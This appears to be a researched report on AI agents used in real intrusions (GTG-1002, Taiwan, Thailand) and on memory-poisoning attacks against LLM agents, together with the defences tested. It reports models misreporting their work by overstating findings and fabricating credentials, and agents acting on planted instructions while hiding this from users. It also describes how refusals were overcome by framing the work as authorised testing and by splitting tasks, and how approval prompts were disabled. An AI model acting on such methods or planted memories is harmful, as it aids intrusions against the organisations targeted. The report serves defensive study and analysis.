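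Dividing the record helped to hide this progression from the model. An instance of Claude can check one login without the list of 30 targets or the plan for the stolen data, both of which the orchestrator can keep. But this doesn't fully explain how the deception worked. Anthropic says that Claude carried out individual tasks without the wider malicious context, but also that it produced comprehensive documentation of the attack. Any instance that compiled this documentation must have had a fairly broad view of the attack.

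The claim of authorised testing may explain this, because a genuine tester's report also lists the weaknesses, credentials and routes found. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the framework or the model checked for a contract. However, some of the work fits the claim badly, since a penetration tester has little reason to sort a client's data by its value to an intelligence service.

The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate on its own and that the pattern emerged "only in aggregate". Catching such a campaign earlier requires linking activity across sessions. *FragBench* (2026), which deals with attacks split in this way, lists GTG-1002 among its incidents.

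### False entries from the attackers' own agent

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and described publicly available information as critical discoveries. These claims came from the attackers' own agent, not from an outsider trying to mislead the group, and the operators had to check the agent's results carefully before relying on them.

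Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a plan depends on many entries. If each entry has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that *n* entries are all correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 5%, the chance that ten entries are all correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An operator who relies on ten unchecked entries therefore has about a 40% chance of using at least one that is false. The chance that all are correct drops below half with 14 entries and to about 8% with 50.

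The 5% figure is an illustration, because Anthropic published no error rate. Errors in an agent's notes are unlikely to be independent. If Claude misreads one tool's output, it may write several false entries at once. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes any particular ten entries more likely to be all correct, but other parts of the record will contain many more errors. Early errors can also cause later ones, which raises the error rate as the record grows. For example, an agent that wrongly records access to a database may plan around data it never had.

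If a reviewer removes four out of five false entries, the error rate falls from 5% to about 1%, and the chance that ten entries are all correct rises to about 90%. Some claims are harder to check than others. A program can test a password by trying to log in, although a failed attempt may alert the victim. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes more knowledge.

This kind of review would probably miss some errors. A false note that a system had no weaknesses would go unchecked, like the false entry for server 112. Anthropic reports only overstatements, but the attackers' next steps were most likely to expose errors of that kind.

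Irregular concludes that the checking slowed the campaign and remains a practical barrier to attacks without human involvement. PentestGPT's automatic check on observations suggests that this barrier may be weakening. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, whose workflow retested whether its agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a cumulative report. Software can do that kind of check in place of a person, but it is less useful for judging whether a discovery matters.

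### Anthropic's response

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use) and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous" and announced a hearing for 17 December. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified that the attackers had not compromised the model's internal code or hacked the company.

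### Doubts about the autonomy and the evidence

Several security researchers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to do things that other users couldn't, in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. (Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation for their own benefit.)

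Part of the disagreement is about what the 80 to 90% measures. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic's own diagram shows at least four steps at which a person checks Claude's work or sends it back. Klein agreed that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", but estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo by a policy think tank, concludes that Claude Code couldn't have run the operation without custom software around it. Anthropic's estimate and this criticism are compatible, because a model can perform most of the individual steps while people do the engineering and make the main decisions.

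Anthropic's evidence for its estimate is harder to assess. It derived the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish the calculation. It says that the pace proves the use of an autonomous model. Several requests a second show that software was sending them, but not how much of the decision-making the attackers had written into the framework beforehand. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its post from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

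The most specific criticism concerned the lack of technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders use to search their systems for an intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. In response, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. There is little dispute about the techniques, since Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and focused its own work on integrating them.

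Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but listed what defenders still didn't know, including where the model had made things up, how often people had intervened and how reliable its output was. Her criticism also applies to the saved state, because Anthropic published no sample file, no example of a resumed session and no count of false entries. Anthropic's account is plausible, since ordinary coding agents resume work from text files in the same way, but outsiders can't check how well the saved state worked.

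The attribution to China also rests largely on evidence that Anthropic has not released. Klein cited the choice of targets and overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution at the time and that a Chinese Embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the attackers may have wanted to be seen.

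Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the complaints about its method. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it includes indicators of compromise and detailed analyses of several campaigns, but no overall figures on misuse. The report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators don't help verify the GTG-1002 case. Google's separate account of the actor that paired Hexstrike with Graphiti makes it more credible that intruders use persistent memory, but it concerns a different operation.

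## Government intrusions in Taiwan and Thailand, reconstructed from agents' files

In July 2026, intruders used AI agents against government networks in Taiwan and Thailand. Outside researchers recovered the attackers' files in both cases, unlike in the GTG-1002 case. The files show in more detail what the agents saved, but they do not always show what the agents read back.

The attackers in both cases ran Hermes, an open-source harness released in February 2026. In Taiwan they combined it with OpenClaw, another open-source harness. Hermes runs continuously and accumulates memory across sessions. OpenClaw loads a memory file at every run, according to a March 2026 warning from Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security (數位發展部資安署). A log of tool output, by contrast, may never enter a context window again, so investigators who recover a file need to establish whether the agent reloaded it.

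### Twelve waves in Taiwan

Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, described the Taiwan intrusion on 12 August without naming the country. Blanchard and Satter of Reuters reported that the Financial Times had identified the target, and that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that government agencies had been attacked. Dream based its account on a 160-megabyte online archive, which it took to be the agents' complete workspace. Exploring ChatGPT (2026), a Substack newsletter, reports that the archive contained 1,395 files.

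SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 attack waves, in which up to eight sub-agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), an analysis by the security company Tenable, dates the waves to 1–4 July. That is an average of one wave every eight hours.

The agents started from one government web portal and mapped 21 systems connected to it. They guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts and tried these accounts on internal systems that accepted the same login. The attackers took at least 2,564 personnel records, along with a user database and internal credentials.

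The agents then turned to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies. Tenable writes that the operation "reached" these organisations, but Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes only scanning them for weaknesses. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that the attackers got into the nuclear agency.

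### What one wave passed to the next

One wave could pass information to the next only through saved files or an orchestrator. For example, once the agents had guessed a password, the framework tested it against every internal system that trusted the login, which it could do only if it had kept the list of accounts.

The framework also kept scores. SecureWorld describes two layers of Bayesian scoring, a method that revises a probability as evidence arrives. The first layer rated individual findings, using evidence such as a positive scan or a manual confirmation. Dream's exact calculation isn't in these accounts, but the standard rule is

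odds after = odds before × P(evidence | finding true) / P(evidence | finding false).

Suppose an agent gives a suspected weakness a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A scanner then reports the weakness, which it is nine times as likely to do when the weakness is real as when it isn't. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 19 also reports the weakness, the odds become 19 to 1, or 95%.

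This works across several waves only if the record contains the evidence as well as the score. If the note contains only "50%", a later agent may run the same scanner, get the same answer and multiply the odds by nine again, which would raise the probability to 90% without new information. Recording the evidence behind each score would prevent this double counting, but neither SecureWorld nor Tenable reports whether the framework did so.

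The second layer rated complete routes of several steps. According to SecureWorld, it multiplied the fraction of steps already confirmed by the estimated probability of an insurmountable obstacle. Taken literally, this would favour blocked routes, so the second term was presumably the probability that no such obstacle existed:

score = (confirmed steps / all steps) × (1 − probability of an obstacle).

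A route with three of its four steps confirmed and a 20% chance of an obstacle would score 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the next wave confirmed the fourth step, the score would rise to 0.8 and the route might move to the top of the list. The saved results of one wave could therefore determine the plan for the next.

The framework calculated a 99% chance of success for its most successful route, which led from the guessed accounts into the internal systems. The route then worked for 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%. This match is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it looks, because all the accounts relied on the same trust between the login system and the internal systems. That makes them closer to one test than to 85. Also, if the formula above is right, a short route can score 99% only when the agents have already confirmed every step, so there would be little left to predict.

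The clearest sign that the framework reloaded saved material is a set of research sessions labeled "Learning Cycles" in its logs. In these sessions, agents searched vulnerability databases, code repositories and security publications for techniques suited to the target's software. The framework fed the results into the next wave. The sessions changed nothing on the target's systems, so they could affect an attack only if later agents received the findings.

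The framework also recorded its mistakes. Dream counted seven false positives that the agents flagged and discarded, including a suspected database weakness that turned out to be an email server timing out. According to the logs, each finding went through six rounds of verification before it entered the confirmed results. This would be a substantial change from the GTG-1002 campaign, in which people had to check the agent's false claims.

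The agents caught seven errors, but nobody has published how many they missed, so it is unclear how well the checking worked. Suppose each of the six rounds misses 30% of the false findings it checks. About 0.07% (0.3^6) of false findings would survive all six rounds if the rounds err independently, but 30% would survive if every round makes the same mistakes. For agents that run on the same model and read the same notes, the rate is likely to be somewhere in between.

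Exploring ChatGPT also reports that the sub-agents had labels from A to Q, 17 in all. One wave used eight sub-agents, which leaves nine labels for the other 11 waves, so the framework must have reused labels or run some waves without labelled sub-agents. A repeated label wouldn't show that an agent remembered its earlier work.

At least some of the saved material was therefore memory in the full sense, but the published accounts don't identify which files contained it. The attackers may have used the memory features of Hermes and OpenClaw, or a separate program may have selected results for each new agent. The accounts describe saved targets, progress and credentials, but no file of standing instructions.

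### How much the agents did alone

Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and wrote that the framework could adapt during the operation without human intervention. Paganini (2026) went further in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, presenting it as apparently the first fully autonomous, end-to-end operation against a government. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

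The ministry instead said, in Reuters' translation, that the hackers combined "manual operations" with attacks assisted by AI agents. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) translates the first part as "conventional hacking". Only "manual" implies that a person did the work, since an agent can carry out a conventional attack by itself. Neither translation specifies which parts people performed.

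Dream and the ministry probably also relied on different evidence. Dream had the attackers' workspace, which can make an operation look more automated than it was. If a person broke into a test server from another computer, for example, the agents' files might not show it. The ministry could examine the systems under attack, but server records of logins by people and programs look much the same. The full archive might settle the question, since it should show how often people intervened during the four days. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, and Tenable notes that no other company has published a technical analysis of it.

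The sources disagree less about the work before the first wave. Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, the chief executive of TokenCore, as saying that people selected the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework. Dream similarly wrote that a system at this level needs careful adjustment to its task and tuning of its decision logic. Presenting the operation as authorised testing overcame the models' initial refusals, a step that SecureWorld attributes to the operators and Tenable to the agents.

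The phrase "manual confirmation" in SecureWorld's description of the scores is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person confirmed a finding, or that an agent tested it individually instead of relying on a scanner. If people confirmed the findings, they helped decide what to attack next.

"Near-autonomous" is a plausible description of the four days, but the evidence doesn't support "fully autonomous". Tenable writes that the ministry confirmed a near-autonomous attack, and attaches Dream's figures to that confirmation. But the ministry's statement, as Reuters and Focus Taiwan report it, contains neither that description nor those figures.

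The claim that this was the first such attack depends on the same definition. GTG-1002 had targeted government agencies in 2025. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a group that compromised six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with support from an AI agent.

The agents' speed left little time to respond, however much of the work humans did. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last recorded wave. The ministry says it has since determined the source, methods and scope of the attack, and that the affected agencies have completed their response.

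### Five logs from Thailand's Ministry of Finance

The Thai files came from a server in Hong Kong that the attackers had left open. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, captured three publicly readable directories there between 9 and 13 July, and described them with security researcher and journalist Bob Diachenko in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). The directories held 585 files, including malware, attack code and scripts written for the ministry's systems, some of which contained stolen passwords.

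Only five of the files are logs of calls that the Hermes agent made. Two contain results from a tool that looks for ways to gain administrator rights. A third lists programs that run with special permissions. The fourth lists containers and files, and includes errors because the agent produced more output than the server could process. The fifth records a search of a web directory connected with the Office of the Permanent Secretary. The directory held office documents, performance assessments and personnel records going back to 2012.

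The logs also show that the operator had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve potentially dangerous commands, a setting Hermes calls "YOLO" mode. The agent could therefore act without approval at each step, but this does not show that it chose its own objectives. Hunt.io reports that the operator instructed it to search the directory of personnel records.

| Question | What the recovered files establish |
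|---|---|
| Did the agent examine ministry machines? | Yes, the logs contain the results |
| Did it search through files? | Yes, including a directory with personnel records |
| Did the attackers have access inside the network? | Yes, according to Hunt.io, on several systems |
| How did they first get in? | Unknown |
| Did they log in to the IT committee's administration panel? | They reached it, but the saved cookies don't prove a login |
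| Did they remove data? | Hunt.io found no sign that they did |
| Did the agent write or run the custom attack scripts? | The five logs don't show it |

Hunt.io concludes that Hermes largely drove the attack, and its summary says the agent coordinated the work. Five search logs are weak evidence for that. A person, the agent or both could have produced many of the other files, such as the scripts for the ministry's mail and data systems. There is stronger evidence that an attacker delegated part of the exploration inside a government network to an unattended agent.

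There is no evidence that data left the network, but the attackers may have copied it later or through another server. Hunt.io captured the server while the intrusion appeared to be in progress, and the attackers' malware could transfer files. The agent's search of personnel records doesn't show that anyone took them. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reported that the ministry had not publicly acknowledged the incident and did not respond to a request for comment.

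Hunt.io describes no recovered file that the agent clearly reloaded as memory. The five logs are output that a later session could have opened, but it reports no evidence that one did. Hunt.io also found a snapshot of the agent's configuration, which contained the password for the agent's web interface and a key for a Chinese internet search service, but no record of targets or progress. Hermes keeps memory across sessions by design, so a memory file may well have existed elsewhere.

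The stolen passwords in the scripts complicate the distinction a little. An agent that runs such a script uses the password even if neither its notes nor its context window contains it, so the script keeps the credential available between sessions as a memory file would. Deleting the agent's notes would not remove this access if the scripts remained.

### Two other exposed servers

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, learned about another Hermes user because the agent made a mistake. The operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, sent an instruction by Telegram, and the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of an isolated folder. This made the whole workspace public, including target lists, keys, attack scripts and session logs.

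In one session on 7 May 2026, after its initial task, the agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, found 84 online installations of a workflow tool. It identified one vulnerable target, but the attack needed a setting that the target didn't have. The agent judged the product a poor prospect, surveyed ten product families and chose another workflow tool, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions. That attack also failed because it required a form that accepted files without a login.

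All of the agent's recovered exploitation attempts failed, while the same operator's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 considers the agent's failures narrow because a target with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to the same attacks. Even so, the evidence from this server favours the account given by Taiwan's ministry, in which an agent and a person worked together. Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the initial task, either because the operator gave none or because it wasn't in the surviving data.

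This server provides the best example of a file made to be reloaded. Hermes has "skills", saved procedures the agent can reuse, and the operator had written one that directed the model to a particular search script. Such a skill is close to a standing instruction for a recurring job, but it doesn't record which targets remain. Unit 42 concludes that the operator designed the whole setup to retain successful procedures across sessions.

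The operator also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. OpenAI could not see the work that the operator's agent did with DeepSeek.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server with more than 13,000 files from an operation that scanned millions of internet-facing systems. A file of confirmed hits indicated that the attackers had compromised more than 900 companies. Most of the stored state belonged to ordinary software. The server also held transcripts from Claude Code and logs from OpenClaw, but their presence doesn't mean that agents kept track of the victims.

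In the transcripts, Claude Code has a narrower role. The operator used it to read the scanner's code, investigate missed targets, review test results and document the project well enough to rebuild parts of it. The scanner took its targets from one file and the type of attack from another. A conventional program can keep a list of millions of targets more accurately and with less computation than a language model can. Finding an agent on a server therefore doesn't show that the operation depended on the agent's memory.

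The project documentation would have helped a later session of Claude Code resume maintenance. The DFIR Report doesn't say whether a later session loaded it, so it may have served as the agent's memory or only as a manual for the operator.

| Case | Relevant recovered files | Evidence that an agent reloaded them |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Findings, scores and logs from 12 waves | Results affected later waves, but accounts don't identify the files |
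| Thailand | Five call logs and a configuration snapshot | None for the logs; the snapshot holds settings, not progress |
| DeepSeek with Hermes | Session logs and saved skills | The operator made the skills for reuse |
| Bissa scanner | Claude Code transcripts, OpenClaw logs, documentation | Reuse is possible, but the published account doesn't show it |

### Agents' files as evidence

Investigators can reconstruct an intrusion from the same records that help an operator resume it. In the Taiwan case, a list of 85 compromised accounts would show the agencies which passwords to change, and a map of 21 systems would show where to look for further access. The scores could show which routes the attackers meant to try next. The discarded findings are also useful, because failed attempts may leave little trace on the target. The DFIR Report used its files to notify victims directly, and Trend Micro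 could match leaked agent conversations to a news report about the intrusions in Mexico.

Unit 42 notes that people working manually would not have left some of this evidence. An agent has to save passwords and plans that a person might remember without writing down, and a verbose agent often saves its reasons too.

Investigators still need to check the files, because they are the attackers' own records and a model may have written them. The GTG-1002 agent claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and an investigator who trusted such an entry would count a break-in that never happened. In the Bissa case, the operator's archives contained more than 65,000 entries but only about 30,000 distinct file names, because the scanner had uploaded the same victims' files repeatedly. Counting entries would have more than doubled the apparent number of stolen files.

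The files do not reliably identify the attacker either. SecureWorld reports that the Taiwan documents used Simplified Chinese for internal status reports and Traditional Chinese for analysis of the target, which Dream considered a sign of a Chinese-language operator. But an agent may have written the reports, and a model can write in whatever language it is told to use. Tenable considered a false flag, meaning evidence planted to mislead investigators, but concluded that the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker. Hunt.io has only low to medium confidence that the operator in the Thai case speaks Chinese.

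Missing files are harder to correct for than wrong ones. The operator Unit 42 investigated had emptied some attack directories, deleted a list of hosts, and set Codex to limit the responses it stored. Unit 42 therefore couldn't count the targets of one batch of attacks or verify how the operator had used Codex. The DFIR Report examined three victims' data closely and found direct evidence of exploitation for one, but the route into the other two is unknown.

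Exposed servers are also a biased sample of intrusions. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups use agents with persistent memory and half of them are careless. If a careless group has a 20% chance of exposing its files and a careful one has a 1% chance, researchers will find on average 10 careless groups and 0.5 careful ones. About 95% of the groups they find will be careless, although the true share is 50%. Any difference in the same direction will make attackers look less disciplined than they are. Careful groups may also organise their agents' memory better.

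The choice of harness adds to the bias. Hermes saves results under predictable names, and Hunt.io's search for such files in open directories returned 575 hits. The search can't distinguish intruders from ordinary users, and it misses groups that use another harness or keep their directories closed. Agents can also expose an operation by themselves, as one did in Unit 42's case. Intrusions that rely on agents may be easier to discover than manual ones, which would make them look more common than they are.

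## False memories planted in agents

In the GTG-1002 campaign, the false entries came from the attackers' own agent. An outsider can also plant them by putting text where an agent will read it. If a security agent saves a false scope this way, it may attack systems it has no permission to test. Most experiments on memory poisoning use email and web assistants, but any agent that saves what it reads is exposed to the same problem.

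### How outside content becomes memory

Suppose the agent that patches 400 servers also reads the team's mailbox. A stranger sends an email falsely claiming that a contractor maintains 40 of the servers. The agent reads it and saves a note that the contractor patches those 40. The session ends, and the email drops out of the context window. A week later, a new session loads the note, and the agent skips the 40 servers.

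In an ordinary prompt injection, a model mistakes text in outside content for an instruction, and the attack has one session in which to work. A saved entry gets another chance in every later session. If the agent has a probability *q* of retrieving the entry and acting on it in any one session, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 5%, this rises to about 79% after 30 sessions, assuming that the entry stays in memory and the sessions are independent.

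Saving the claim about the contractor also removes the evidence against it, which was that it came from a stranger's email. In the next session, the claim appears among the agent's own notes, next to facts from colleagues and orders from the user. Its wording may also have become more confident, as it did in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. A false fact can also act as a standing instruction. "A contractor patches these servers" has the same effect as "skip these servers", but a filter that looks for commands is less likely to catch it. An attacker who can write to memory hosted by a model's provider could pass orders to an agent in the same way.

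*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, 2026) identifies four channels through which content enters an agent's memory and nine structural weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. In tests on the MPBench benchmark, agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively were easier to exploit. However, this design also helps agents resume long jobs.

### Early attacks on shared memory

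*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory without direct access to it. The attacker was an ordinary user who sent queries and read the answers. The agent kept records of past queries to use as examples, so the planted records could later distort its reasoning about a different query. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of over 95% for planting records with MINJA.

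These conditions were idealised. The attacker could talk to the agent directly, and could harm other users only if they shared a memory with the attacker. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) excludes malicious users from its experiments as less realistic. The 95% figure also counts records the agent stored, a much weaker result than harm to a victim.

Other early attacks planted different kinds of false memory. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used false records of successful past work, which an agent may copy as a proven method. In a demonstration described by Princeton University, a malicious user got a fake system message into the memory of Eliza, an agent that can send money. Eliza later sent a legitimate user's funds to the attacker's wallet. The false memory carried over to new sessions and to other platforms.

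### MemGhost and the single email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of shared memory. Their attacker sends one email to the owner of a personal assistant and can neither question the assistant nor see what happens. They trained a small language model to write the emails, using a simulated assistant for feedback, and called the system MemGhost.

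An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a new session because of the memory. Language models judged the results on 56 cases kept out of training. In the background runs, the agent checked the mailbox on a schedule with no user present.

| Agent and model | Background run | User asks for a mail check | User also asks what the agent did |
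|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |

The last column mostly measures whether the user finds out about the false memory, rather than whether the attack is prevented. When the user asked OpenClaw for an account of its actions, the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected a later session in 48.2%. The user gets a warning but still has to delete the entry.

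A verbose model can also warn the user by accident. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases when a user was present, but only 21.4% of the attacks stayed hidden, because the model printed its reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues expect such attacks to get harder to notice as agents become less verbose.

The 87.5% success rate overstates the risk from an arbitrary false memory. Zhang and colleagues inserted each of 200 candidates directly into OpenClaw's memory and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. If the other 92 would always have failed, the success rate over all the candidates would have been about 47% (0.875 × 108/200). The higher figure is still relevant to a careful attacker, who could also discard weak candidates beforehand.

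Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite memory files through outside content, which seems to contradict these results. But they tried this only in an initial exploration, and simple attempts also failed for Zhang and colleagues, whose five handwritten types of attack had a 0% success rate against both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Agents that resist handwritten attacks can evidently still fail against emails written by a trained model. The two groups also used different agents and set-ups, which may explain part of the difference in results.

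### How long a planted entry keeps working

*Trojan Hippo Bench* tests how well a planted entry survives. Das and colleagues gave an email assistant four kinds of memory and planted an entry meant to make the agent send the user's message to the attacker when the user discussed a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. Without defences, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases on GPT-5-mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions.

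*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose memory normally discards old entries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. One type of agent kept only the most recent text, so ordinary injections disappeared once its window filled. The researchers' injected entry survived throughout the 20 unrelated tasks that followed because it made the agent return to the entry's source and save the entry again.

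The other type used a searchable database of 3,000 entries. It accumulated about 240 copies of the planted text, or 8% of the database, but about 23 of the 50 entries returned by the search were malicious. The test favoured the attacker, though, because the researchers gave the agent 300 rounds of tasks that steered it towards the hostile content. One accidental visit would probably leave far fewer copies.

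Gadgil and colleagues put hostile text directly into an agent's files, skipping the planting stage. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and counted how often it carried out the attacker's aim in ten trials.

| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Promote a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
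| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each aim used a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but its score of zero understates the risk because the model moved the instruction into the project's most trusted file and told the user to follow it.

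A refusal doesn't remove the entry either. When the researchers repeated the attack after an unrelated session, Opus refused to expose the key every time, but the hostile text was still in its files at the end of all ten sequences. Opus tended to report suspicious text and leave the user to delete it. If the user then switched to a cheaper model, that model would load the same text. Haiku's compliance rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the later one, because by then the project contained code from the first attack, which made the request look normal. Cleaning such an agent would mean finding that code as well as the original entry.

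Delayed effects also make testing harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a study in *IEEE Access* of 2,614 simulated sequences of attack steps. Two of the four attack types studied, slow drift and backdoors that wait for a trigger, could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

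### Laboratory rates and real attacks

In the MemGhost experiments, the hostile email was already in the inbox. A real one would first have to get past spam filters and a company's mail gateway. If those blocked 90% of such emails, a success rate of 87.5% would fall to 8.75% per email sent. Zhang and colleagues reply that hostile text can also arrive from a hacked account, a mailing list or a forwarded message, which a sender check wouldn't stop. They are right that sender checks can't establish whether a claim is true, but the success rate of a complete attack, including delivery, remains unknown.

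The agents also started with clean workspaces, and the researchers didn't test whether a false memory would survive weeks of merging and summarising. A busy agent might lose the entry or come across the truth. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course report, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant credible memories. When the target agent could look up facts with tools, it often gave the correct answer despite seeing the false memory.

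There is some evidence of real use. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on ToxicSkills, a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub, a public registry for agents. The skills altered the agents' memory files so that the attack would persist. They also cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory for every project on the machine. Anthropic has since blocked that method. Both attacks required a user to install software, whereas MemGhost requires only an email.

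Researchers have also attacked the memory of ChatGPT and Gemini, but Das and colleagues describe such demonstrations as largely proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before companies patched them. Public evidence supports the claim that criminals have tampered with agents' memory, but the evidence on how often they succeed and how much damage they do is much weaker. Known cases may be a poor guide to the total, since users notice nothing unusual when such an attack succeeds.

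### Labels, screening and separation

A provenance label lets an agent treat a stranger's claim differently from its owner's order, but only if the label stays attached when the agent edits the entry. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how an agent can launder a claim from an untrusted web page by summarising it, because the summary looks like the agent's own work. In Louck's design, a separate monitor records the claim's true origin, and rewriting the entry can't raise its authority. Only the user's approval of a specific action or confirmation by at least two independent trusted parties can do that, and two copies of the same web page don't count as two parties. The drawback is that correct information from outside also has to wait for confirmation before the agent can act on it.

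Several groups have tested ways to filter hostile text or keep it apart from instructions. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared its own design with some of these defences on the Trojan Hippo attacks. The table shows the results for the other defences. In the last column, "yes" means that the attacker searched for new attacks against that defence.

| Defence | Tested by | Result | Did the attacker adapt? |
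|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside text | Yang and colleagues | Over 60% of attacks succeeded | No |
| Classifier that checks each email | Zhang and colleagues | Missed 91.6% | No |
| Model trained to ignore outside instructions | Zhang and colleagues | Saved 49.1% of false memories | No |
| Monitor that reviews all the agent's actions | Zhang and colleagues | Missed 93.5% on OpenClaw, 40.4% on Claude Code SDK | No |
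| Comparison of related memories | Jiang and colleagues | 0–70% succeeded, depending on model and memory | No |
| Model that audits each retrieved entry | Jiang and colleagues | 0–5% succeeded | No |
| Four rules for memory | Das and colleagues | 0–5% succeeded in most set-ups | Yes |

One version of the first defence failed because the retrieved memory was outside the markers instructing the model not to obey text from the current web page. The markers therefore no longer covered hostile text once it had moved from the page into memory. The figures from Zhang and colleagues may slightly overstate the attacker's success. A rate of 49.07% is impossible with 56 cases but matches 53 out of 108, so this test apparently included the cases used to train MemGhost.

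Screening entries one at a time can also miss an attack spread across several of them. *MemIncept* (2026) presents an attack in which several queries each look harmless but together bias the agent. For example, one note might say that a contractor looks after some servers, and another that contractors apply their own updates. Together, the notes could lead the agent to skip updating those servers, though neither tells it to.

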